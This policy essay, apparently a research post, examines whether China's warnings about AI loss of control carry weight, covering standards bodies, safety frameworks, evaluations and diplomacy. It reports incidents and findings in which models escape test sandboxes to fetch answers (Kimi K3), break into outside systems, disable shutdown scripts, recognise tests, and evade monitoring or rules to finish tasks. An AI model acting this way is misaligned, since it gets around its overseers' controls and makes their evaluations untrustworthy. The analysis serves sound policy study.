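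Hu calls the behaviour 行为越界, roughly "overstepping". It can happen because someone deliberately misleads the model, because the model is looking for a way to reach its goal, or because a configuration mistake gives the model access it should not have. Better configuration would fix the last problem but would not make a model stop at a limit. Hu also warns developers against relying on written instructions, because a prompt that forbids internet access is no substitute for disconnecting the model.

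Hu writes that the incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control or conscious, and that some tests ran without protections that public products have. The last point is fair reassurance for ordinary users, but it is less reassuring about the laboratories where developers run such tests, because the models escaped there.

Hu then admits that although China has a foundation of safety assessments, standards and industry practice, its evaluation methods "still need improvement" (仍有待完善) for research and testing, for high-risk autonomous abilities, and for monitoring after a product is in use. An unreleased model that resists its developers would fall under the first two, so these gaps cover much of the loss-of-control problem.

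Hu proposes stronger independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and new tests whenever a model gets a major update, more tools or wider permissions. Hu also wants procedures for reporting incidents and clear responsibility for high-risk training. CAICT cannot impose any of this because it is a research institute, and a bad result in its tests does not by itself stop a release.

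### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions of AI. Its Chinese name translates more closely as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, and "network" describes the organisation better than "association".

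Setting up a network was partly a way to avoid choosing between rival institutions. During 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions that seemed to be competing to become China's safety institute, and there were several websites in the name of such an institute. The association brought together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and each kept its independence.

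One surprising member was the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and had little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests to balance the safety researchers.

The association has no published staff numbers or budget. In June 2025 its listed telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and it had no formal secretariat. Its leaders said they had the government's support. Singer and colleagues found this credible, although the exact relationship was unclear. There was no sign that the association had powers over companies. It did not test models itself, unlike the British and American institutes, which test models from companies in their countries. It is unconfirmed whether the association has since gained staff, money or powers.

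Some of its members do test models. According to Singer and colleagues, the tests range from whether a model's answers damage China's national image to whether it would help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also directs a separate safety institute for the city of Beijing, and this institute appears to evaluate Chinese models.

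The association deserves to be taken seriously more for the people involved than for its powers. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan chaired the expert committee behind the 2021 ethical norms on human control. Such people can advise the government directly, and Singer and colleagues expected the association to matter mainly by increasing their influence. But that influence is hard to observe, and by mid-2025 it had not led to a requirement for rigorous safety tests of China's frontier models.

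### Safety frameworks and industry promises

A developer's safety framework normally explains which abilities would make a model too dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. In its late 2025 AI Safety Index, the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute found no public framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai).

Zhipu has since released a risk framework for open-weight models, published with Concordia AI in September 2026, according to *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Zhipu also issued a statement on the cybersecurity abilities of its GLM-5.3 model, and assessed and strengthened the model's safety before releasing the weights. The framework came late, because Zhipu had signed international commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 under which companies were to publish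 one by the Paris summit in February 2025. It may also commit Zhipu to less than a policy on its own models would, because it covers open-weight models in general.

In a recent paper co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy", Thorbecke reports. The warning does not oblige DeepSeek to hold back an agent that behaves badly in tests. It is unconfirmed whether DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud has published a framework since the index came out.

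ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is at an earlier stage but has made the clearest organisational change. On 14 October 2026 its AI research division, Seed, announced an "Alignment & Preparedness" department and began recruiting for it worldwide. According to 新智元, the job descriptions include promoting professional third-party testing and working with universities on frontier safety. The department's value will depend on whether its staff can delay a release, which cannot be determined from a job advertisement.

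In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance close to CAICT. The commitments include having safety teams, testing models by attacking them as an adversary would, and supporting research on frontier safety. In October 2026, Hu was still calling for steps to put the industry's commitments into practice so that safety requirements would not "remain on paper" (停留在纸面).

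Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, questioned whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies discuss. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, though he also acknowledged the need for balance. Thorbecke objects that faster development is the wrong response. Speeding up to learn about the risks would also be dangerous, because a company that starts building tests only after it sees serious misbehaviour won't have them ready when it needs them.

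### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The most detailed Chinese framework comes from a state-backed laboratory rather than one of the large companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. Under its two kinds of threshold, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend development or use.

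The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas. Four relate closely to loss of control: uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The other three are cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and manipulation of people.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models stayed below the yellow line for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models crossed it. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation.

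These results are more than a year old, and the models have become much more capable since. The results also depended on the design of the tests. In the laboratory's other self-replication tests, which encouraged copying, more than half of the models showed a tendency to copy themselves. Because a model can pass in one setting and fail in another, a company that wanted a favourable grade could choose the easier setting, and no regulator has made either test compulsory.

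The laboratory's framework doesn't bind other developers either, but a company could save time by adopting its thresholds instead of inventing its own.

### How much testing developers publish

Chinese developers still rarely publish safety results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, counted 857 model releases by nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for 3.6 per cent of them (about 31), 新智元 reports.

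The count of 857 must include many minor versions that companies might reasonably not retest, so the share with published safety results could be higher for flagship models. But "safety results" can mean tests for offensive answers, so the share with published tests for deception or resistance to shutdown is probably lower. Companies may also run tests that they do not publish. A regulator might see those results, but outsiders cannot use them to check a company's claims.

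Independent testing has begun to fill part of the gap. On 26 October 2026, 方寸跃迁 (Fangcun Yueqian), a Chinese safety company, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. The company ran 34 tests on seven Chinese and foreign models, using only public access.

The largest improvements over DeepSeek's earlier V4 models were in how the model treated users. In simulated mental health crises, evaluators flagged 20.2 per cent of conversations as harmful, down from about 70 per cent. In tests of whether the model manipulates users into staying, they flagged 4.55 per cent, down from 73.64 per cent.

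The results on control were more mixed. In 80 simulated workplace tasks in which a performance target conflicted with the rules, the model never broke the rules on its own initiative. But the evaluators also found that when a goal conflicted with rules, the model sometimes got around them and avoided monitoring to finish the task.

The model also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 77 to 95 per cent of cases where the safety conflict was obvious. The share fell to between 25 and 67 per cent when the evaluators presented the tasks as ordinary engineering or research. A perfect score on an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use. The problem also occurs outside China. Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suspected a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, though the figures come from different tests and are not comparable.

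Models were usually much less suspicious of the evaluators' unpublished tests than of well-known public ones, whose questions may have leaked into the training data. If TC260 publishes the test for a future Chinese standard, models may learn to recognise it, but if it keeps the test secret, companies and foreign governments will find the results harder to trust.

Chinese policy leaves outside scrutiny of AI models largely voluntary. According to The Straits Times, the standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and the official approach also envisages outside bodies and security researchers testing open models. The government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates. Outside testers can examine an open-weight model without asking its developer, but only after its release.

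### What happened with Kimi K3

On 7 August 2026, Frontier Security, an American firm, reported that Kimi K3 had got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. The model found a connection that had been left open and used it to fetch the answers. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) quoted the firm's chief executive, Yaron Singer, as saying that the model lacked the necessary guardrails.

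The test environment used free software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Frontier Security ran the test independently of the institute, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The institute called the firm's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and blamed the firm's setup of the software, according to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings.

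Both sides could be partly right. A bad configuration would explain how the model got out, but the model still took the answers instead of solving the tasks. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs an AI security company, was not surprised. He said that if developers give a model a goal without stating the limits very clearly, it may find its own way to reach that goal. That makes the incident a modest example of misalignment, but it does not illustrate loss of control well, because nothing suggests that the testers could not stop the model.

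It was also much less serious than the American incidents of that summer, since Kimi K3 did not attack anyone else's systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by the British and American state testing bodies, found that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cybersecurity. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American model, 每日经济新闻 reports. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

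Moonshot declined to comment to the newspaper, but its Kimi team had discussed the general problem before the incident, in a technical report of 27 July. The team wrote that more capable agents explore their environments more aggressively and may try to cheat for rewards. It had moved its agents into more strongly isolated virtual machines during training, at least partly because their unexpected actions had caused crashes in early experiments.

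In October Moonshot went further with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). While preparing to release the weights, the company had found material on cyberattacks and defence in the training data and training environments. The model's ability to research vulnerabilities had also grown as training expanded. Moonshot removed this material from two stages of training and kept the model's general programming skills.

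This suits an open-weight model better than a filter on its answers, because users can remove the filter. It would also limit the damage an escaped agent could do. But it does not make the model more willing to respect limits, and a user with enough data and computing power could train some of the lost ability back. Moonshot has not publicly linked the change to the August incident.

### How the authorities responded

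Two days before the Kimi K3 report, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published *AI开始“自己做决定”，国家安全部发出安全提醒* (2026), a warning about AI models that escape. It described how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and warned that such behaviour could have unthinkable consequences if it spread to government, finance or energy. It also called closed models "black boxes".

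The ministry's advice was for users, not developers. It told the public to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin, protect personal information and not give AI full access to their devices. It told officials to keep secret documents out of online AI tools. This advice is sensible, but it would not prevent a Chinese laboratory's model from escaping a test.

The warning came too early to mention Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so the omission proves nothing. No similar warning seems to have followed. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote an article about the danger advanced models pose to China's critical infrastructure. The examples The Straits Times gives from it are American.

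Hu's article may contain the closest thing to an official comment on Kimi K3. Hu mentions models that obtained test answers through outside channels, and says that taking public test material does less harm than breaking into a working system. This closely fits the Kimi K3 case, though Hu does not name the model.

A regulator had reasonable grounds for not acting against Moonshot. No outside system was damaged, a foreign company had run the test, and the British institute disputed the company's account. Existing legal duties mostly cover content and damage to networks. A recall would also have achieved little, because Moonshot had published the weights on 27 July and could not retrieve the copies.

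It would have been easier for Chinese regulators to request information from Moonshot. In the United States, 29 members of the House of Representatives pressed OpenAI to explain how it monitors its agents during tests, and 22 wrote to Anthropic, according to 每日经济新闻. The incidents behind those letters were worse than Moonshot's. The letters carried no penalty, but they made the companies' conduct a public matter. Chinese regulators may have questioned Moonshot in private, but then other Chinese developers could not learn from the answers.

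### Enforcement over content and over control

The AI rules that Chinese regulators demonstrably enforce are about content. Content problems routinely delay chatbot filings, and the CAC also runs campaigns against products already in use. In June 2025 it reported that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. The targets included apps that undress people in photographs and services that had skipped the required filing.

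The corresponding public total for loss of control is zero. This is partly because forbidden content appears in public every day, while a model that resists its developers would probably do so first inside a laboratory. A regulator would learn of it only from its own inspectors, the company or an outside test. It would also need a legal basis to act and a reliable way to confirm what had happened, and Hu's article acknowledges that the testing methods are incomplete.

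The count of zero may also miss some cases. Regulators do not publish most of the filing process, so a local office could have delayed an agent because of its behaviour without outsiders knowing. But a secret delay would do little to warn other companies. After the CAC's campaign, by contrast, developers of undressing apps know what to expect.

After Xi's September 2026 meeting with President Trump, China and the United States announced a new "channel" for reporting AI incidents to each other. Thorbecke points out that it would work only after something had gone wrong, and that China declined an American call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon dispute. The channel also depends on each government learning of incidents in its own country, and it is unclear whether a Chinese developer would have to report an AI system's escape if it harmed nobody.

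## Whether the language shows priority or stays declaratory: the competing readings

Foreign analysts explain China's warnings about losing control of AI in four main ways: growing concern, diplomacy, a wish to keep the Party in control, or talk about a danger that Chinese officials and companies do not expect soon. The warnings have become more specific since 2024, and some of them appear in texts written mainly for Chinese readers. But so far they have placed very little burden on Chinese companies and officials.

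### Growing concern

Sheehan and Singer make the most careful case that the concern is real. After studying the second Framework, they concluded that Beijing, by working through technical risks and countermeasures, might be "giving real weight to what has been predominantly symbolic rhetoric". Committees can turn technical detail, unlike slogans, into standards and tests. The third Framework and Xi's speech in Shanghai, both from 2026, continued in this direction. By September of that year, Reuters judged in an article in The Straits Times that the Chinese authorities saw AI escaping human oversight as "serious enough to plan for".

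*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the LessWrong forum, notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan groups AI incidents with earthquakes and epidemics, and infers that Chinese officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. That inference is too strong, because the monitoring list that groups them also includes unusual movements in finance, and the plan's list of actual emergencies leaves AI out.

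MIRI argues in a July 2026 memo that China has been open to working with other countries on AI rules since 2017 or earlier. For example, it cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. But a government may want global rules so that it can help write them, whether or not it fears losing control of AI. MIRI also compiled the memo to show that China wants to coordinate, and does not weigh evidence to the contrary.

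The best reply to all three is that officials can write detailed language without giving anything up. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers genuinely believe climate change is dangerous, because worry about energy security alone would not explain their enormous effort to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. By contrast, no Chinese authority has publicly given up a valuable AI product or slowed a profitable industry to prevent loss of control.

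If concern about loss of control is growing, it should appear in the standards and laws now being prepared. This reading would be weaker if TC260 finished its planned risk-grading standard without any measure of how a system behaves, and a general AI law then also omitted loss of control.

### Diplomacy

The warnings may instead serve China's bid to lead global AI governance and its criticism of closed American models. Thorbecke agrees with part of this view, writing that the third Framework also came out in English and was "clearly aimed for Western audiences". But Thorbecke does not think the concern is fake, and says in the same column that Chinese policymakers are paying attention to the risks.

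The evidence in MIRI's memo supports the diplomatic reading better than the memo's own. Every statement it quotes from a Chinese leader, diplomat or ministry was made to an at least partly foreign audience, at venues including Davos, the UN Security Council and the Shanghai conference. Official warnings about AI also often come with complaints about American policy. The state security ministry called closed models "black boxes" when it warned about escaping AI, and the *Qiushi* essay moved quickly from human survival to export controls.

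TC260 dropped its warning about deceptive, self-copying AI from the filing rules, which Chinese companies effectively had to follow. Similar warnings grew longer in the Framework, which is voluntary and has an official English version.

A text written only to advertise China would probably not criticise Chinese products. Chinese companies are known abroad for open-weight models, yet TC260 warns that users can remove these models' protections and that developers cannot recall every copy. The May 2026 guidelines on agents, which are addressed to Chinese agencies and industry, also list loss of control as a risk. Officials can believe a warning and also use it in an argument with Washington.

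The diplomatic reading would be harder to defend if Beijing imposed a burdensome requirement on its own developers, such as reporting every time a model escapes a test environment, without publicising the requirement abroad.

### Control by the Party

Channing Lee of SCSP argues that the main tension in China's AI debate is between control and speed, whereas Americans argue over safety and speed. According to SCSP, the party-state's immediate concern is whether the spread of AI weakens the Party's "command over information, data, and social order". Lee also questions whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. Lee accepts that loss of control appears in Chinese policy, but thinks the people who work on it have much less authority than the security and industrial agencies.

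In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), republished from the New York Times, Lily Kuo writes that Beijing's response to a rogue AI "could be simple": pull the plug, shut down the internet and detain those responsible. A government with this much power over networks may well feel less threatened by rogue AI than an American laboratory does.

That confidence would be partly justified, because Chinese authorities could probably cut off a dangerous system faster than most governments could. But they would first have to know about it, and a blackout in China would not stop copies running on servers abroad. A blackout would also become more disruptive each year as hospitals and power companies hand more work to agents.

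Chinese media coverage gives this reading some support. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on more than 60 mainland Chinese media items about four Western essays on advanced AI. The items generally presented the Western arguments as urgent and credible, but often avoided sensitive subjects such as the Party's control. Chinese readers can evidently find a good deal of discussion about whether people will be able to control AI, but much less about who would control it.

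The strongest objection to Lee's account comes from the third Framework, in which TC260 describes models that disable shutdown scripts, hide their abilities and break into outside systems. None of this is political, and a model could do all of it while giving orthodox answers about Chinese history. The Party's wish for control is also a reason to take such behaviour seriously, because the Party cannot command a system that nobody can stop. Thorbecke similarly argues that Xi's self-interest in keeping order leaves a "narrowing window" for cooperation on risk. Lee's account therefore explains why the Party cares about control better than it shows that the Party is unconcerned about losing control of AI.

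This reading could be seriously weakened by even one case in which regulators held back a model for resisting shutdown in a test, although its political answers were faultless. Their concern would then have to extend beyond information and social order.

### Powerful AI without superintelligence

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". "Pilled" is internet slang for convinced, and ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. The companies would then expect AI that can do most human work, but not AI that leaves humanity far behind. Warnings about human survival could be sincere and still concern something that few people in the industry expect soon.

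jacquesthibs offers this only as an impression of companies. Extending it to officials is a further step, though there is some evidence for that too. The Politburo readout of 2025 does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Huawei's Eric Xu has also questioned whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to meet the risks that worry American companies.

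Opinions on this have changed quickly, however. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted that China was not even AGI-pilled. Chinese laboratory leaders now discuss recursive self-improvement openly. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in this work, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. These plans do not prove a belief in superintelligence, since a company may pursue self-improvement and still expect the gains to level off.

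*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that went viral in September. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips, and expects AI to write them equally well within six months to a year. Liu also imagines a future in which a few companies control most resources and everyone else makes do with weak AI. The post shows that at least one person in a leading Chinese laboratory is thinking seriously about superhuman AI, but in the translated passages Liu fears the people who will own it, above all Anthropic. That fear is closer to Lee's question about whose control than to a fear of AI escaping.

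A more basic weakness of this reading is that loss of control does not require superintelligence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from superintelligent. An official who considers superintelligence a fantasy still has a practical reason to ask whether an agent will stop when told to, and TC260 now treats failure to do so as a present flaw in AI models.

The declaratory reading would be weaker if a Chinese ministry or developer restricted the use of AI to build better AI, for example by pausing a self-training run until people had checked the result. Such a limit would be hard to explain unless someone expected the process to improve AI a great deal.

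### Who the texts are for

If the texts are mainly for foreigners, the diplomatic reading gains. If they are mainly for Chinese officials and companies, they are more likely to reflect what the government thinks and plans to do. Sheehan and Singer examined this for the second Framework and found evidence on both sides:

| Signs of a foreign audience | Signs of a domestic audience |
|---|---|
| Both of the first two versions had official English translations | The Framework is useful mainly to Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers |
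| TC260 wrote that version 1.0 was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative | The first version led to work on Chinese standards within months |
| It calls for countries to share information on AI threats | TC260 released it during China's own cybersecurity week |

They concluded that the audience was mainly domestic. Their best evidence is that China didn't present the Framework at the UN General Assembly a week after the release, though this was an ideal opportunity to impress foreigners with its views on safety. Instead, China launched an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" there, which encouraged other countries to follow its example in spreading AI through their economies.

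The argument from standards is weaker for loss of control than for the Framework as a whole. The standards that came into force after version 1.0 covered the labelling of AI-generated content. They show that Chinese standard-writers use the Framework, but not that anyone has used its passages about AI escaping control.

The English translations are weak evidence for either reading. TC260 released all three versions in September, so the third may not have been timed for Xi's visit to the White House ten days later. Xi's speech is a better example of tailoring for foreigners, because the official English version leaves out the equal weight he gave to development and safety in Chinese.

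The answer also varies by text. Xi spoke in Shanghai to an international audience and mostly promised development aid, while the agent guidelines assign tasks to Chinese agencies and companies.

### What the concern has cost

A warning is more convincing when someone has to pay for it. The five tests of priority give this result for loss of control at the end of 2026:

| Test | The record | Result |
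|---|---|---|
| Is the language specific? | TC260 describes shutdown resistance and deception; Xi's wording is general | Yes, in the lower-ranking texts |
| Does it bind anyone? | No enforceable duty on developers | No |
| Does the state fund or staff the work? | State institutes test models; there is no known dedicated budget | Partly |
| Does anyone enforce it? | No public case | No |
| Does it hold against growth? | No public case of a delayed product | No evidence that it does |

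The most detailed language comes from the bodies with the least authority. TC260 can describe a model that disables its shutdown script, but it cannot order companies to test for this behavior. Xi could have such a rule written, but he has spoken only of preventing loss of control. TC260's detailed language would need Xi's authority behind it to become binding, most likely through a law or a ministry rule.

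Growth targets are much firmer than the language on loss of control. According to SCSP, the "AI Plus" campaign aims for adoption of agents and new AI devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Loss of control has no numerical target or deadline of its own. Officials may have to explain a missed adoption target, but they probably won't be questioned about ignoring runaway agents until there is an accident.

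The lack of enforcement may be a weaker guide to future enforcement than it would be in another country. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites a 2025 report that calls China's AI enforcement "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven". Regulators may leave a problem alone for years and then, once the leadership wants action, move against thousands of products within weeks. A serious accident with a Chinese model could therefore lead to enforcement very quickly. But the same pattern would make a new rule less reliable, because regulators could turn their attention elsewhere when the campaign ended.

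Chan compares AI safety with climate policy and dates China's stronger commitment on climate to the late 2000s. The lack of costly action on AI safety today therefore does not show that it will never come. Chan also argues that Chinese policymakers must see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand, which would make American pressure a poor way to bring about such a change.

### *Global Times* and the call to slow down

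Beijing's reaction to an American proposal to slow AI development looks at first like evidence that its own warnings are empty. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development to allow more time to manage the risks. The state-backed tabloid *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said AI should develop openly and inclusively for the good of all humanity, as Anadolu's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026) reports.

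Even a Chinese leader who was terrified of losing control of AI would probably have rejected Amodei's proposals as a package. Such a leader might have welcomed more time, but according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei's essay also urged Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his claim that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

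In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had already attacked an Anthropic policy paper for advising the US government to slow China's AI development instead of seeking dialogue. By September, Chinese state media therefore had reason to see anything from Anthropic as an attempt to contain China.

*Global Times* did not object to the warning itself. A few days before the editorial, it reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and it did not attack them. Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* includes a translation of the report.

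The editorial argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Although laboratories may learn about failures more slowly when they cannot share findings, the paper was using the risk to argue against American policy, as the diplomatic reading would predict.

Beijing could have shown more concern by offering a slowdown on equal terms, without the chip controls, but there is little sign that it wanted one. According to SCSP, Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Trump had his own reasons for saying so, but neither government agreed to slow down.

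### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released the third Framework, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. Chen's article lists six risks:

1. Hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to threaten political security.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster.
3. Foreign spies collect more data, and Chinese users leak it.
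4. Certain countries monopolise AI through export controls, technical standards and closed models.
5. AI strains the law and social order.
6. AI changes how countries fight wars.

AI escaping human control is not among them. Chen comes closest under the fifth, mentioning opaque algorithms and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for an automated decision. Under the third, Chen warns that outsiders could take over the permissions that popular open-source agents, nicknamed "lobsters", hold on a user's device. Hackers could do this even if the agent obeys whoever controls it.

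Lee considers the article the clearest evidence that the Party puts its own control first. The article does show what the state security ministry puts first, but that ministry's job is to catch spies and political enemies, so its minister would naturally list dangers that come from people. The ministry also knew about dangers from AI itself, since it had warned the public in August about the model that broke into Hugging Face.

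According to SCSP, the remedies Chen wants include stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be created swiftly. That system could include tests for models that resist shutdown, but its designers would have to take them from another source, such as the Framework. None of these measures implies slower growth. Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* notes that despite such worries, China plans to advance in all areas of AI under "AI Plus".

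Within two days, bodies linked to the same regulator published quite different lists of dangers. The list from TC260, a technical committee, includes deception and refusal to obey, which Chen's list leaves out. But Chen is a minister, so a ministry deciding what to fund would have good reason to start with Chen's list.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

China and the United States agreed in 2026 to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that, before the two sides met, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China. Thorbecke thought each side could realistically aim to learn what the other feared and what it was doing about it.

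After Xi's visit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The dialogue's name is therefore a new label for AI in general, and it is almost no evidence of what Chinese officials expect or whether they now take superintelligence seriously.

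The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are harder to reconcile. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders as far apart. The next day, jacquesthibs reports, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to jacquesthibs, China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

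In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The new understanding, as Bessent described it, covers far more decisions but is vaguer. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer watches a screen while software chooses the targets. The understanding also concerns what commanders delegate to machines, and would not address a model that escapes from a laboratory.

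Chinese military policy gives little sign of a matching commitment. SCSP finds hardly any evidence in public doctrine that the armed forces favour restraint, and the readout of the Politburo's July 2026 session on military modernisation contains no warning about human control.

The short Chinese record is weak evidence against the diplomatic reading, because if Beijing used the language of control mainly to impress foreigners, it had good reason to publicize an agreement with the American president. The American officials may have overstated what Xi had agreed to, or Xi may not have wanted to restrict the military. A Chinese military regulation that required human approval for certain attacks would be far better evidence than either government's summary.

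### Western declarations under the same tests

Several Western statements would also fail these tests. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. MIRI quotes it as saying that AI should be developed and used "in a manner that is safe", but it placed no enforceable duty on the signatories. Sheehan and Singer point out that the main American guidance on AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is as voluntary as the Framework.

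On language alone, Xi now sounds more worried about AI than Trump does. Trump has called AI safety concerns a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). He said in September that "whoever wins AI wins". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House that month, while Trump resisted curbs.

The United States and Britain do better than China on staffing and scrutiny. Both have state institutes that test leading models, and members of Congress have publicly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. But the Trump administration's priority, like Beijing's, is to keep developing AI quickly.

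The European Union has gone further in law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the preamble mentions models that copy themselves, a danger also listed in TC260's first Framework. Since the EU ties this concern to a legal duty, it is fair to expect China to do the same.
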